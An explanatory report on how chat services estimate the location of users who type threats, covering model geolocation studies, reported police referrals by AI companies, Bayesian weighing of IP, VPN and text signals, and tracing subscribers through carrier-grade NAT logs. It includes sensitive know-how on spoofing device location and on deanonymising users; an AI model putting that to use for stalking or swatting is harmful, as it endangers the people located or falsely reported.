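The 25 km column matters more for choosing a police force, and the better model placed more than half of the photos within that distance. Neither model is its maker's most capable, so these figures may well underestimate what is possible now. However, 38% of the photos were from North America and only 7% from Africa.

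A correct answer gives the place where the photo was taken, which may not be where the user is. The user may have taken it last summer, found it online or deliberately faked it. Shi and colleagues designed a privacy tool that changes a few small details in a photo so that it seems to show another place. The tool cut the share of photos that Gemini-3-Flash located to within 1 km from 25.7% to 3.8% and raised the typical error to over 1,000 km, while the photos still looked much like the originals. A swatter could use the same technique to support a false address.

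### Why accuracy in use is probably lower

Staab and colleagues wanted profiles with personal details, so they limited their data to 381 forums where such details were likely, including forums for individual countries and for people living abroad. Even so, they could find a location for fewer than half of the 520 authors. The accuracy figure leaves out all the others, but a chat service also has to deal with users who reveal nothing.

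Suppose 20% of serious conversations contain usable cues and a model locates 86% of those users correctly. If it guesses in the rest and is right 10% of the time, its overall accuracy is 0.20 × 86% + 0.80 × 10%, or about 25%. The 20% and the 10% are invented, and nobody seems to know the real values. The message from the man in Leeds would belong to the 80% without usable cues, since nothing in it points to his own city.

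Scoring rules also make results look more useful than they are. Staab and colleagues labelled each profile with the most exact place a reader could deduce, so the correct answer for some profiles may be only a country. But when the label was Cleveland, they counted "Ohio" separately from correct answers. Khan and colleagues are more lenient and count a prediction as successful if it gets the wider area right, so "England" would be a success for the man in Leeds, although it wouldn't show which police force covers him.

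All of these text benchmarks ask where someone lives. None of them tests whether a model can tell that the user is away tonight.

The amount of text matters as well. Zaman and Garimella repeated their test with shorter parts of each history. For half of the users whose country the model settled on correctly, the first 5% was enough, and that was the smallest part tested. But the volunteers had written about a thousand messages each on average, so 5% could still be dozens of messages, while someone who opens a new account to type a threat might write only three.

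A chatbot service should get better results in some cases. People may be more candid with a chatbot than on a public forum, and the service can read everything in the account instead of a sample. Newer models are also likely to do better than GPT-4, which is more than three years old. But these advantages don't help when the text contains no information about the user's location.

### Whether a model knows when it is guessing

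A service could tolerate low overall accuracy if it could tell which guesses were likely to be right. The obvious method is to ask the model how confident it is in each guess. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the guesses it makes with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) notes that modern language models tend to be overconfident, so substantially fewer than 90% of the guesses they make with more than 90% confidence may be right.

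The most relevant test, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), had six leading models judge writers' ages from their text. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so the confidence score depended mainly on which model gave it. Models might do better with location, because they can point to clues such as a tram line or a supermarket, but that needs testing.

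Models may be overconfident partly because of how people ask. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six freely available models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers presented as a user's. Presenting a model's answer as the user's improved calibration by up to 26%. A safety team could easily try this by telling a model that its guess that the user is in Edinburgh came from a colleague, then asking the model to assess it.

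A service could also measure a model's calibration itself, by comparing the model's guesses with the locations of users who have chosen to share them. If 700 of 1,000 guesses made with 90% confidence are right, the service can treat "90%" as 70%. But this correction helps to sort good guesses from bad only if the model is right more often when it is more confident. If guesses made with 60% confidence are also right 70% of the time, the service learns how often the model is wrong in general, but not which guesses to trust more.

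## Finding a threatened person who is not the user

Even a perfect estimate of the user's location may not help locate the person they threaten. A service that knew which flat in Leeds the man was typing from would still not know where in Glasgow his former partner was. Even if she uses the same chatbot, nothing in his message links him to her account.

The user's location can help find the threatened person if the two share a home, a school or a workplace. The service then has to be right about both the user's location and the link between the two people. Suppose a man in the United Kingdom types that he is going to hurt his mother when she gets in. When MaxMind gives a British city as a user's location, the user is within 50 km of it about 77% of the time. If 90% of people who write such a sentence live with their mother, the lookup gives roughly the right area for her in 0.77 × 0.90, or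 about 69%, of cases. If he threatens a former partner instead, and only 30% of former partners live in the same area, the figure is about 23%. The 90% and 30% are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two kinds of error are independent.

The evidence a service needs can also depend on where the user is typing. If a user writes from his office network that he is going to hurt his manager, the IP address may lead to the building where they both work. The service needs to know who employs him if he writes this from home, because the IP address then leads to his home.

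### Who the threatened person is

| Threatened person | What carries the location | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A named institution | The name, which anyone can look up | It has several sites, or the name is vague |
| A named private person | The full name, with a town or an employer | Many people share the name, or the person has moved |
| An unnamed relative or partner | The user's identity, which gives police a starting point | The two live apart, or the account has a false name |
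| A contact known only online | A username and the platform it belongs to | The user is wrong about where the contact lives |
| The user, threatened by someone at home | The user's own IP address or stated address | The user is writing from somewhere else |

An institution is usually the easiest target to locate, because a reviewer can look up its public address without knowing anything about the user, who may be far away. In April 2026 the FBI accused a North Carolina woman of planning an attack on a Jewish school in Houston, according to Shay's *North Carolina woman arrested after allegedly planning attack on Houston Jewish school* (2026). Houston is more than 1,000 km from North Carolina. Shay mentions no chatbot, but if the woman had typed such a plan into one, a service that relied on her IP address would have alerted police in North Carolina instead of Texas.

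Someone who threatens a real target may also give a false identity. In December 2025, someone posted on the customer-service site of Kakao, a South Korean internet company, that there were explosives at its offices and at those of its competitor Naver. Cho (2025), in *Naver tells employees to work from home after bomb threat posted online*, reports that police searched one building in Seongnam, near Seoul, and another on the island of Jeju, since two companies can have several sites. The poster claimed to be a pupil at a middle school in Gwangju, a third city. That pupil had reported identity theft to the police ten days earlier, so the self-reported location was probably that of another victim.

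Sometimes only the user's location can identify the threatened institution. According to the US Department of Justice, a Bluesky user who had written about buying a gun in Texas added, "Good thing I live next to an elementary school". Police needed his home address to work out which of the state's thousands of elementary schools to protect, so an IP lookup would not have been enough.

A private person's name is much weaker evidence of location than a school's name, because many people share a name and a chat company has no official register to search. The name becomes useful when the user adds another detail, such as the shop where the threatened person works. Police can do more with a name than the company can, if the alert reaches a force that has some reason to search for that person.

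Phrases such as "my ex" or "my dad" contain no location, so the best lead is usually the user's identity. Police who know who he is can check for earlier complaints about him and ask his relatives where the other person lives. The man in Leeds gave a first name, which would help an officer who already had his file but hardly anyone else. This approach can fail when it is most needed, because someone who has left a violent partner may have kept her new address from everybody he knows.

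A user may not know where someone he knows only online is. Suppose he tells a chat service that he will hurt someone he argues with in a game. The game's operator has that person's IP address and perhaps a billing address, but the chat service has only a username. The most useful information the chat service can give police may be the exact username and the name of the game, so that they know which company to ask. If the user also gives an address, it could be wrong. In the Wichita swatting case, a gamer was mistaken about where his opponent lived.

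An IP address is most useful when the user is the one in danger. If a woman types that her husband is threatening her from the next room, and both their phones are on the home Wi-Fi, her IP address is evidence of where they both are. That no longer holds if she has fled to a friend's house or switched to mobile data. The broadband contract may also be in her husband's name, so police who ring the customer to check the address could reach him instead of her.

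A victim who isn't the user may want to know where the aggressor is. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* describes a woman, called Doe in court papers, who is seeking her stalker's ChatGPT conversations. A court had found him incompetent to stand trial, and a procedural mistake then led to his release. One of her lawyers said OpenAI could shed light on his "location and plans". Because the stalker is the user, the service has direct evidence of his location.

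### A sheriff's office with no county

On September 26, 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, wrote to Claude that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's". At about 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that she had a new gun. Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’* quotes both messages from the arrest report, via the local broadcaster WINK News. Most coverage describes the target as the Lee County Sheriff's Office. No county appears in the quoted message, though she may have named one elsewhere in the conversation.

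The United States has roughly 3,000 sheriffs, but someone who writes "the sheriff's" almost certainly means the local one, so the user's location identifies the target. An IP lookup could easily have pointed to the wrong office. Bonita Springs is at the southern edge of Lee County, and Naples, the next city down the coast, is in Collier County, which has its own sheriff. A lookup that returned Naples would be off by only about 20 km, and MaxMind counts a result within 50 km as correct.

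In this case the alert reached the right place. According to the arrest report, as summarised in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's systems monitor conversations for key phrases and threatening content. They passed these messages to a human review team because of their severity, and the team reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained the woman at her home without incident, and an intelligence detective from the sheriff's office took over. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, reports that court records list a felony charge from September 30 and says it found no public comment from Anthropic on the case.

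None of these accounts explains how anyone traced the chat to her home. Anthropic may have passed on her name, email address or billing details, any of which could have been better evidence than the IP address. It's also unclear which agency Anthropic contacted first. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the company informed local police, while Constantin and Tom's Hardware refer only to law enforcement. If Anthropic called the sheriff directly, somebody at the company worked out the county, but if it called a national agency, that agency may have done so.

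### School threats in Texas

The San Antonio case had a clearer target. On August 11, a 22-year-old man allegedly wrote to a chatbot about shooting at a nearby elementary school. Tom's Hardware, quoting earlier coverage, calls the conversation "an Anthropic AI chat." Authorities identify the school as Serna Elementary School, according to WBAP's *Man Arrested After AI Chats Detail Alleged Plan To ‘Shoot Up Kids’* (2026). The FBI alerted the police, who arrested him on a felony charge of making a terroristic threat. His bail was $250,000.

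The school was near the suspect, so the same city police could protect it and look for him. It is unclear how the FBI learned of the chat. Anthropic may have reported it, but Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026) omits San Antonio from its count of American cases since August in which the company went to the police.

A second Texas threat, against the school district in the small town of Charlotte, shows what police can do before they know who wrote a message. KSAT's *ACSO* (2026) doesn't name the platform, so the case may not involve AI. The FBI told the Atascosa County sheriff about the threat, and the district's interim superintendent got a call at around 5:30 a.m. School opened on time with locked doors, no visitors and searches at the entrance.

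The name of the district was enough to protect the pupils on the first morning, but finding out who wrote the threat took longer. Officers first took an 18-year-old into custody on a warrant from an earlier assault charge, and later decided that he had no connection to the threat. Computer forensics then led investigators to two juveniles. The sheriff's office said that getting digital evidence from technology companies can take time.

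### Threats against Anthropic

On August 14, three days after the San Antonio chat, a San Francisco man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Freedom Bunker attributes this to a police report that the San Francisco Standard obtained. Anthropic banned the account and told the San Francisco police four days after the message. By September 4, the man had not been arrested or charged. He told the Standard that he had been joking, according to The American Prospect.

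Here the user named a person, but the threat was as easy to locate as one against an institution, because Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco and could ask Amodei where he was. The company therefore can't have spent the four days locating him, although it may have needed some of them to assess the threat or identify the user. A chat company will almost never know that much about a threatened person.

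Anthropic told police that the man was going to kill everyone at the company but gave them no transcripts, according to the news site Common Dreams. The site objects that officers therefore couldn't judge the threat for themselves. They also couldn't search the transcripts for clues to where he lived or worked. An officer who knows the city might recognise a street corner or a bar that a reviewer wouldn't, and a summary probably leaves such details out.

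Some of the people who threaten Anthropic are much farther away. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that in June Anthropic's security staff told police about an Oklahoma man who wanted a refund and wrote that he would come to "your office" with his pistol. Anthropic already knew which place was threatened, so the man's location was useful for estimating how soon he could get there.

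In November a man near Seoul, angry at Claude's answers, threatened to go to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, or to send explosives there as cargo. Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which contacted South Korea's National Police Agency. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026) reports that Korean investigators traced the IP address and checked it against other details to find his home in the city of Namyangju. It is unclear whether Anthropic supplied that IP address. Officers searched the flat on December 2, found no explosives and decided he was not a danger.

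Police searched the man's home eight days after the messages. Police sources say that Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately. If that's right, most of the delay came afterwards, as the case passed between two countries' agencies and investigators looked for the man. The delay did little harm because he was an ocean away from his target and wasn't serious, but it would be far too long if a user were threatening someone in the next town. Accounts differ on how the case ended. The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*, an AFP report, says police closed it, while IBTimes UK says they were still considering charges. These could both be true if police had closed only the search for explosives.

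Anthropic has begun to report threats routinely to police departments across the United States, according to The American Prospect. It told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and its security staff were already tracking several of the people it later reported. Tracking could also help locate someone, since after several weeks the staff may have learned the person's home town or workplace, or seen a consistent set of IP addresses. They would have no such history for a user who opens a new account and types one threat.

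### A former girlfriend in Florida

Only one of the reported AI cases closely resembles the case of the man in Leeds. In March, a man in Florida wrote to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the Palm Beach Post. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation.

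The case shows that a company can report a threat against a private person and that police can then find the user. Knowing how and how soon they found the woman would be more informative, but Tom's Hardware doesn't mention whether the man named her, whether she lived near him or whether anyone warned her. If police reached her only by questioning him, the same approach would fail if a user had already set off for the victim's home.

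### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two family members at home and five children and an educator at a secondary school, then died by suicide. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier but had not told the police, according to Mother Jones (2026). Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that OpenAI judged the conversations, which concerned gun violence, to be below its threshold for a referral. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026 for failing to warn police.

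OpenAI decided that the threat wasn't serious enough, so it didn't get as far as choosing a police force. Location was probably not the main obstacle. An estimate that got only the province right would have been enough to choose a force, because the Royal Canadian Mounted Police covers Tumbler Ridge and most of the rest of British Columbia.

The alert might not have needed to name a target either. Local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by the shooter, according to Mother Jones. An officer who received the account holder's name could have connected it with that history and thought of the family and the school, even if the chats mentioned neither. Business Today's description of the chats includes no named school or town. Nobody can know whether a visit in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting the following February.

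The two deaths at home also show the risk of searching a conversation only for the name of a target. Someone who writes about attacking a school may be a danger first to the people they live with. Locating the two victims would have required the shooter's own address, and the service would have had evidence of it from the IP address and the account, whatever the conversation said.

### Why the known cases are a poor guide

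Journalists learned of these cases because police made an arrest or searched a home, a newspaper obtained police records, or people died. A referral that reaches the wrong police force leaves much less trace, because an officer may close the file before the case reaches a court.

Suppose a company makes 100 referrals, of which 70 reach the right force and 30 the wrong one. If half of the 70 lead to an arrest that makes the news and none of the 30 do, the public will hear of 35 referrals, all of which reached the right force. The true success rate is 70%, but if it were 99% or 40%, every referral in the news would still have reached the right force. The real numbers aren't public. Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, but Tom's Hardware points out that it doesn't count the referrals Anthropic makes on its own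 initiative.

The targets in the known cases were also unusually easy to locate. A school and a sheriff's office have published addresses, and Anthropic knows the address of its own headquarters. Anthropic has an obvious reason to report threats against its staff quickly, and reporters have an obvious reason to write about them. Threats against partners, relatives and neighbours may be much more common among chatbot users, but the Florida case is the only evidence of what happens after such a threat, and it doesn't show how anyone located the woman.

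## Combining signals that agree or conflict

An IP address may point to one country while the user's own words point to another. One way to weigh such clues, used in the ranking of British tram cities, is to multiply each place's share of the possible writers by how well the message fits that place. When there are only two possibilities, the same calculation is easier with odds.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 (or 3 to 1). Odds of *O* correspond to a probability of *O*/(1 + *O*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for updating odds on one piece of evidence, and the rule extends to several independent ones:

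odds after = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × …

- "Odds before" come from whatever the service knew before it looked at this user's signals, such as the share of its users who are in the place.
- Each *L* is the likelihood ratio of one signal: the probability of seeing that signal if the user is in the place, divided by the probability of seeing it if the user is somewhere else. A ratio above 1 supports the place, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 has no effect.
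- "Odds after" take all the signals into account.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives an example in which Andrew and Betty are equally likely to pick you up at the airport. The car is blue, which is half as likely with Betty as with Andrew. The driver honks, which is four times as likely with Betty, and the car got there before you, which is twice as likely with Betty. The odds that it is Betty are 1 × 1/2 × 4 × 2, or 4 to 1. Multiplying is valid only because the signals are independent. For instance, Betty is no more likely to be late when she drives the blue car.

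The next three cases use the rule. Their probabilities and ratios are all invented.

### A German broadband line and a mention of Cologne

Suppose 4% of a service's users are in Germany, so the odds that a given user is there start at 4 to 96. An IP lookup returns "Germany" for the user's home broadband line. If lookups return Germany for 99% of the users who are there and 0.1% of those who aren't, the likelihood ratio is 990 and the odds rise to about 41 to 1, a probability of 98%. The user also mentions Cologne. If people in Germany do that 20 times as often as people elsewhere, the odds rise to 825 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

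A user's mention of Cologne barely changes the estimate of the country, because the IP lookup had already almost settled that. It changes the estimate of the city more, but leaves it uncertain, since someone in Hamburg might mention Cologne while planning a weekend there. Cologne has about 1.3% of Germany's population. If people there are 30 times as likely to mention the city as other people in Germany, the odds that the user is in Cologne are about 0.4, a probability of 28%. Suppose the lookup also returned Cologne, and that it does so for 70% of users in the city and 0.5% of users in the rest of Germany. That multiplies the odds by 140 and raises the probability to 98%.

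### A Dutch VPN address and a user who says they are in Leeds

A service can compare two countries by dividing the probability of each signal if the user is in one by its probability if the user is in the other. In the table's example, the service has four times as many users in the United Kingdom as in the Netherlands, and someone in the United Kingdom is 500 times as likely as someone in the Netherlands to write "I'm in Leeds". The table gives the odds that the user is in the United Kingdom, for an ordinary Dutch address and for a Dutch address that the service recognises as a VPN's.

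| | Ordinary Dutch address | Known VPN address |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before | 4 | 4 |
| Likelihood ratio of the address | 1/1,000 | 1/2 |
| Likelihood ratio of "I'm in Leeds" | 500 | 500 |
| Odds after | 2 (67%) | 1,000 (99.9%) |

An ordinary Dutch address is strong evidence against the United Kingdom and outweighs what the user wrote. The United Kingdom remains the likelier country only because the service has more users there. The address of a VPN's Dutch server has almost no weight, because customers in either country can select that server. The invented ratio of 1/2 is close to 1 and allows for Dutch customers being somewhat more likely to choose a server nearby. The true ratio could even be above 1, since age checks give British users a reason to choose a server abroad.

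The right-hand column applies only if the service recognises the VPN. *A Multi-Functional Web Tool for Comprehensive Threat Detection Through IP Address Analysis* (2024) notes that this is less likely for obscure or custom VPNs. If the server were unlisted, the service would use the left-hand column and be unsure about a user who had told the truth.

The ratio of 500 is also right only if the user is probably honest. A swatter who wants police to go to a house in Leeds would write "Leeds" from anywhere, so the ratio for such a person is about 1. The odds then fall from 1,000 to 2, and that 2 comes almost entirely from the service having more British users.

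### A Brazilian mobile address and a hotel in Lisbon

A user complains about noise in their Lisbon hotel, and the message comes from a Brazilian mobile network. Suppose the service has 20 times as many users in Brazil as in Portugal, and someone in Portugal is 1,000 times as likely to write such a complaint as someone in Brazil. Before considering the IP address, the odds that the user is in Portugal rather than Brazil are 1/20 × 1,000 = 50 to 1.

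Half of the users in Brazil have a Brazilian mobile address, compared with 0.5% of all users in Portugal. The address therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/100, which lowers the odds that the user is in Portugal rather than Brazil to 0.5. The service would conclude that the user is probably in Brazil.

That calculation wrongly treats the two signals as independent. Hotel guests are mostly travellers, and a phone with a Brazilian SIM normally keeps a Brazilian IP address while roaming. If 5% of hotel guests in Lisbon have a Brazilian mobile address, the ratio is 5%/50%, or 1/10, and the odds are 5 to 1 for Portugal, or 83%. A conflict between the address and the text is therefore no sign of lying here, because honest travellers often produce it.

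### Counting the same evidence twice

In Lisbon, the link between the signals made the conflict less surprising. More often, a link makes agreement less impressive.

Chat services can improve a model's answers by including the user's city, estimated from the IP address, in its instructions. If the instructions say "London" and a reviewer asks the model where the user is, it may answer "London" and cite a remark about the Underground. The reviewer then seems to have two signals, the IP lookup and the model's reading of the conversation, but the model may only be repeating the lookup. Suppose the lookup and a reading of the text alone would each multiply the odds that the user is in London by 10. Starting from even odds, two independent signals would give 100 to 1, or 99%. If the model only repeated the lookup, the odds should be 10 to 1, or 91%. Nobody seems to have measured how often models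 repeat the lookup in this way.

A service can avoid the problem by giving the conversation to a fresh model that hasn't seen the IP-based location. It should also remove the chatbot's messages, or at least mark them. If the chatbot recommended London restaurants because the IP address pointed to London, the transcript contains the city's name even though the user never typed it.

Billing country and phone number have a similar problem, because people usually get both in the country where they live and keep both when they leave. Suppose 95% of users in the United Kingdom have a British card, compared with 5% of users in Spain. A British card then multiplies the odds that a user is in the United Kingdom rather than Spain by 19. If a British phone number had the same ratio and were independent of the card, the two together would multiply the odds by 361. But if, among users with a British card,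 98% of those in the United Kingdom and 80% of those in Spain also have a British number, the number multiplies the odds by only 98/80, or about 1.2, and the two signals together multiply them by about 23.

Two geolocation databases may agree because they share a source, such as a registry record or geofeed. Klein and colleagues combined databases, router names and other hints to locate routers. Each source added a weighted score to the city it supported. The method kept conflicting cities as candidates, each with at least a small probability, until the delays between neighbouring routers favoured one. On routes the researchers had verified, the method reduced the median error with DB-IP's data from 207 km to 5 km.

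But combining sources made the results from the best one, IPinfo, slightly worse. The share of routes with a mean error under 200 km fell from 97.5% to 93.0%, apparently because misleading delays outweighed correct entries. The researchers also warn that their measure of agreement can't detect a database error that happens to fit the delays. A chat service can't check its signals against anything like the delays between routers, so agreement between its sources could be even less reliable.

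### Asking the user

A chatbot can resolve many conflicts by asking "Where are you right now?" The answer is current, and a VPN or roaming SIM doesn't affect it. The chatbot can also honestly say that it needs to know the country to give the right emergency number. Asking "Are you in London?" is less reliable because a distracted user might just say yes, and the answer would again only repeat the lookup's result.

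There seems to be no published figure for how often chatbot users in crisis answer when asked for their location. The nearest evidence comes from helplines and is mixed. *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, based on interviews with helpline staff, found that every service needed basic details, including a name and a location, before it could send help to someone at imminent risk of suicide. Staff sometimes couldn't respond because they lacked these details. A university team in China that ran a hotline during the pandemic had the same difficulty. Its account, *Challenges and recommendations for mental health providers during the COVID-19 pandemic*, calls the caller's location critical but warns that people in crisis are much less likely to tolerate this kind of questioning.

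Neither gives a response rate. *Temperature extremes contribute to suicide-related help-seeking through multiple pathways* reports that counsellors at a crisis service in Louisiana recorded the person's age in about 44% of conversations and race or ethnicity in about 20%, but it gives no figure for location. Counsellors probably chose not to ask in some of the remaining conversations, so the gaps don't show how often people refused to answer.

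All of these people had contacted a helpline, and most presumably wanted help, but the man in Leeds has an obvious reason to lie or stop typing. Of the two methods, only asking could locate his former partner, but asking where she lives might also warn him that somebody is about to call the police.

### Requesting device location

The other option is to ask the user's browser or phone for its position. W3C's *Geolocation API* (2022), the web standard for such requests, specifies that the browser returns coordinates, the time it obtained them, and a radius in metres that should contain the true position with 95% confidence. In the Lisbon case, a position in the city with a radius of 30 metres would show that the user was there, unless they had faked it.

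A GPS position can be accurate to a few metres, but the approximate position that Chrome users on Android can share instead is much coarser. PPC Land's *chrome on android now lets users share approximate location with websites* (2026) gives its radius as about 1.5 km, without citing a source, and equates this with three city blocks, which is usually a much shorter distance. Either distance is small enough to identify the town. Websites receive approximate and precise positions through the same request, so a service has to check the radius to tell which kind it has received.

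If a desktop computer reports its location with a radius of 25 km, it may have looked up its IP address. With a VPN on, the "device location" would then be the VPN server's city, and treating it as a second signal would again count the same evidence twice.

A location request can fail because the user refuses, the device can't find a position, or the request times out. If the user has switched to another tab, the browser waits until they come back, so a reviewer who reads the conversation an hour later will probably get nothing. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) reports that people often block unexpected requests by reflex, and that Chrome stops showing requests for a week after a user dismisses three. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence that someone is hiding.

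Users seem more willing to share their location when they start the process themselves. In Google's trial of a button that users click to share it, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it had 20% more successful requests. Google was promoting its own feature, though, and people looking for a flat have more to gain from sharing their location than someone who has just typed a threat.

Anyone can easily fake a position by entering coordinates in Chrome's developer tools, and the W3C standard offers "no guarantee" that a position is real. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* treats both GPS coordinates and typed addresses as unverified claims. A genuine position can also be out of date. One example in the W3C standard accepts positions up to ten minutes old, and someone driving at 100 km/h would cover about 17 km in that time.

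### When to leave the location open

An internet standard for describing location estimates, *Representation of Uncertainty and Confidence in the Presence Information Data Format Location* (Thomson and Winterbottom, 2015), recommends deciding that someone is inside a region only if the probability is at least 50%. This probability is the confidence of the estimate multiplied by the share of its area that overlaps the region.

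Suppose a lookup returns Leeds with a 50 km radius at MaxMind's 67% confidence. West Yorkshire Police, the force for Leeds, covers about 2,030 of the circle's 7,850 square kilometres, or 26%, so the chance that the user is in its area is 0.67 × 26%, or about 17%. The real figure is probably higher, because this calculation assumes people are spread evenly over fields and cities. Still, the lookup alone is enough to place the user in the United Kingdom but not to choose that force.

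Software that has to choose between regions can take the most probable one, according to the same standard. A chat service's staff can also ask another question or report two candidates instead of one.

A good test is to change the least certain number and see whether the answer changes. In the Lisbon case, if people in Portugal were only 100 instead of 1,000 times as likely to write the complaint, the odds for Portugal would fall from 5 to 0.5, and Brazil would become the more likely country. Unless the service has measured that ratio, it should keep both countries in its report.

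### Passing on an estimate

Thomson and Winterbottom warn that people tend to read a single point on a map as certain. Their standard describes an estimate as an area together with the probability that the person is inside it. If that probability is missing, software that follows the standard assumes 95%, which would make a circle from MaxMind look much more reliable than the company claims. They also say to round the area up and the confidence down, and advise against showing confidence in ways a reader could miss, such as faint shading.

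A phone call or an email to the police can follow the same principles in plain words. For the user in Lisbon, it might read:

> The user is probably in Lisbon, Portugal, but possibly in Brazil. At 23:14 UTC on 3 October, they wrote that they were in a hotel in Lisbon, but did not name it. Nobody has confirmed that they were there. The message came from a Brazilian mobile IP address, which is normal for a Brazilian phone roaming in Portugal. We have no device location. The billing country, entered in 2024, is Brazil.

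The message gives each signal's source and time, so an officer can discount the billing country and see that the hotel is only the user's claim. It gives no percentage because the 83% came from invented ratios. A service that had measured its own ratios could add "about 80%". If the user later writes that they are on the way to the airport, the service needs to send a new estimate, or officers may keep looking for them at hotels.

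## From an IP address to a street address

A geolocation database estimates where people use an IP address. An internet provider's subscriber records are more exact. They show which customer had the IP address at a given time and usually include a name and street address. Anyone can buy a database lookup, but normally only the state can make a provider hand over a subscriber record. A chat company that wants someone sent to the right home therefore has to give police the details the provider needs to find the record.

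In a British case from 2024, a time zone error sent police to the wrong address. A national helpline was worried about somebody who had contacted it, and gave police the details of the person's mobile internet connection. A member of police staff selected the wrong time zone when requesting data from the operator, which sent back data that didn't match the caller. Officers realised this after talking to the occupants, obtained the correct data and visited the right address. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from the watchdog for British surveillance powers, says the delay did the caller no harm.

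### Finding one subscriber among many

Suppose the man in Leeds sends his message on a Sunday in July. British clocks are then an hour ahead of UTC, so the chat service's log shows 00:40 when his phone shows 1:40. Getting from that log entry to his flat takes five steps:

1. The service finds the entry for his message, which should contain the IP address, the time and the source port (the port number from which his connection arrived).
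2. Police find out from the registries' public records which operator holds the address, and ask that operator for the subscriber.
3. Many phones share the address through carrier-grade NAT, so the operator searches its CGNAT log for the subscriber who had that port at that moment.
4. The operator sends police the subscriber's name and address.
5. Officers go there and find out whether he is the person who wrote the message.

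Part of the operator's CGNAT log might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Public address | Port | From (UTC) | Until (UTC) | Subscriber lives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192.0.2.1 | 20,001 | 23:31 | 23:52 | Norwich |
| 192.0.2.1 | 20,001 | 00:36 | 00:58 | Leeds |
| 192.0.2.1 | 20,002 | 00:20 | 00:49 | Brighton |

Only the subscriber in Leeds had port 20,001 at 00:40 UTC. If the service didn't record the port, the operator can't distinguish him from the subscriber in Brighton, or from hundreds of others who may have shared the address at the time. If an officer assumes 00:40 is British Summer Time, the operator searches for 23:40 UTC and finds the household in Norwich instead.

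A wrong time zone is probably more dangerous than a missing port number, because the operator may find exactly one subscriber and see nothing odd in the result. Without a port number, it will usually find too many subscribers and know that something is missing. In a case from IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, a member of staff selected 2019 instead of 2018 in a request about an IP address, and police arrested an innocent customer.

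In RFC 6302, *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011), the internet's main standards body advises services to log the source port with every IP address, and the time to the second from a reliable clock. Some CGNAT equipment gives a port to another subscriber almost immediately, so a clock that is a few minutes off can point to the wrong person. The RFC recommends UTC over local time with a time zone because the time zone can get lost as people pass the information on. It also covers load balancers, which distribute incoming connections among a service's servers. If only the servers behind them keep logs, the user's port may never be recorded.

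RFC 6302 is a recommendation, and many services have ignored it. *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, a later draft on the same problem, notes that servers don't routinely log source ports. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether it logs them. The port matters much less for IPv6 addresses, which subscribers seldom have to share.

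An operator may be able to narrow the list without a port if its log also includes the destination of each connection. The operator could then look for subscribers who were connected to the chat service at 00:40. With a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT, several subscribers might well match.

### What Europol found

Europol, the EU's police agency, surveyed investigators about CGNAT in August 2016. Greg Mounier, of its cybercrime centre, reported that CGNAT caused problems for police or prosecutors in every member state, and that most internet providers couldn't identify a subscriber when a legal order gave only an IP address. In some countries, half of investigations involved a mobile IP address, and 90% of those addresses were behind CGNAT. Police had dropped or delayed cases as a result.

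In 2017 Europol called for an end to CGNAT, with a public campaign that used the question "Are you sharing the same IP address as a criminal?" A security consultant quoted in SecurityWeek's *Europol Looks to Solve IP-Based Attribution Challenges* called this a scare tactic. Europol's survey is ten years old and the slides don't give the number of respondents, so its percentages may not hold today. But operators still use CGNAT widely, and an order with no port number is as hard to answer as it was then.

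### How long providers keep the records

The operator must also have kept its log. A 2006 EU directive required providers to keep such data for six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice annulled it in April 2014 as a particularly serious interference with people's rights, according to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*. National rules have differed ever since. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), found in July that some member states imposed no duty to retain data, while the others varied in what providers must keep and who can see it. A companion EPRS briefing reported that the European Commission was still considering a new law.

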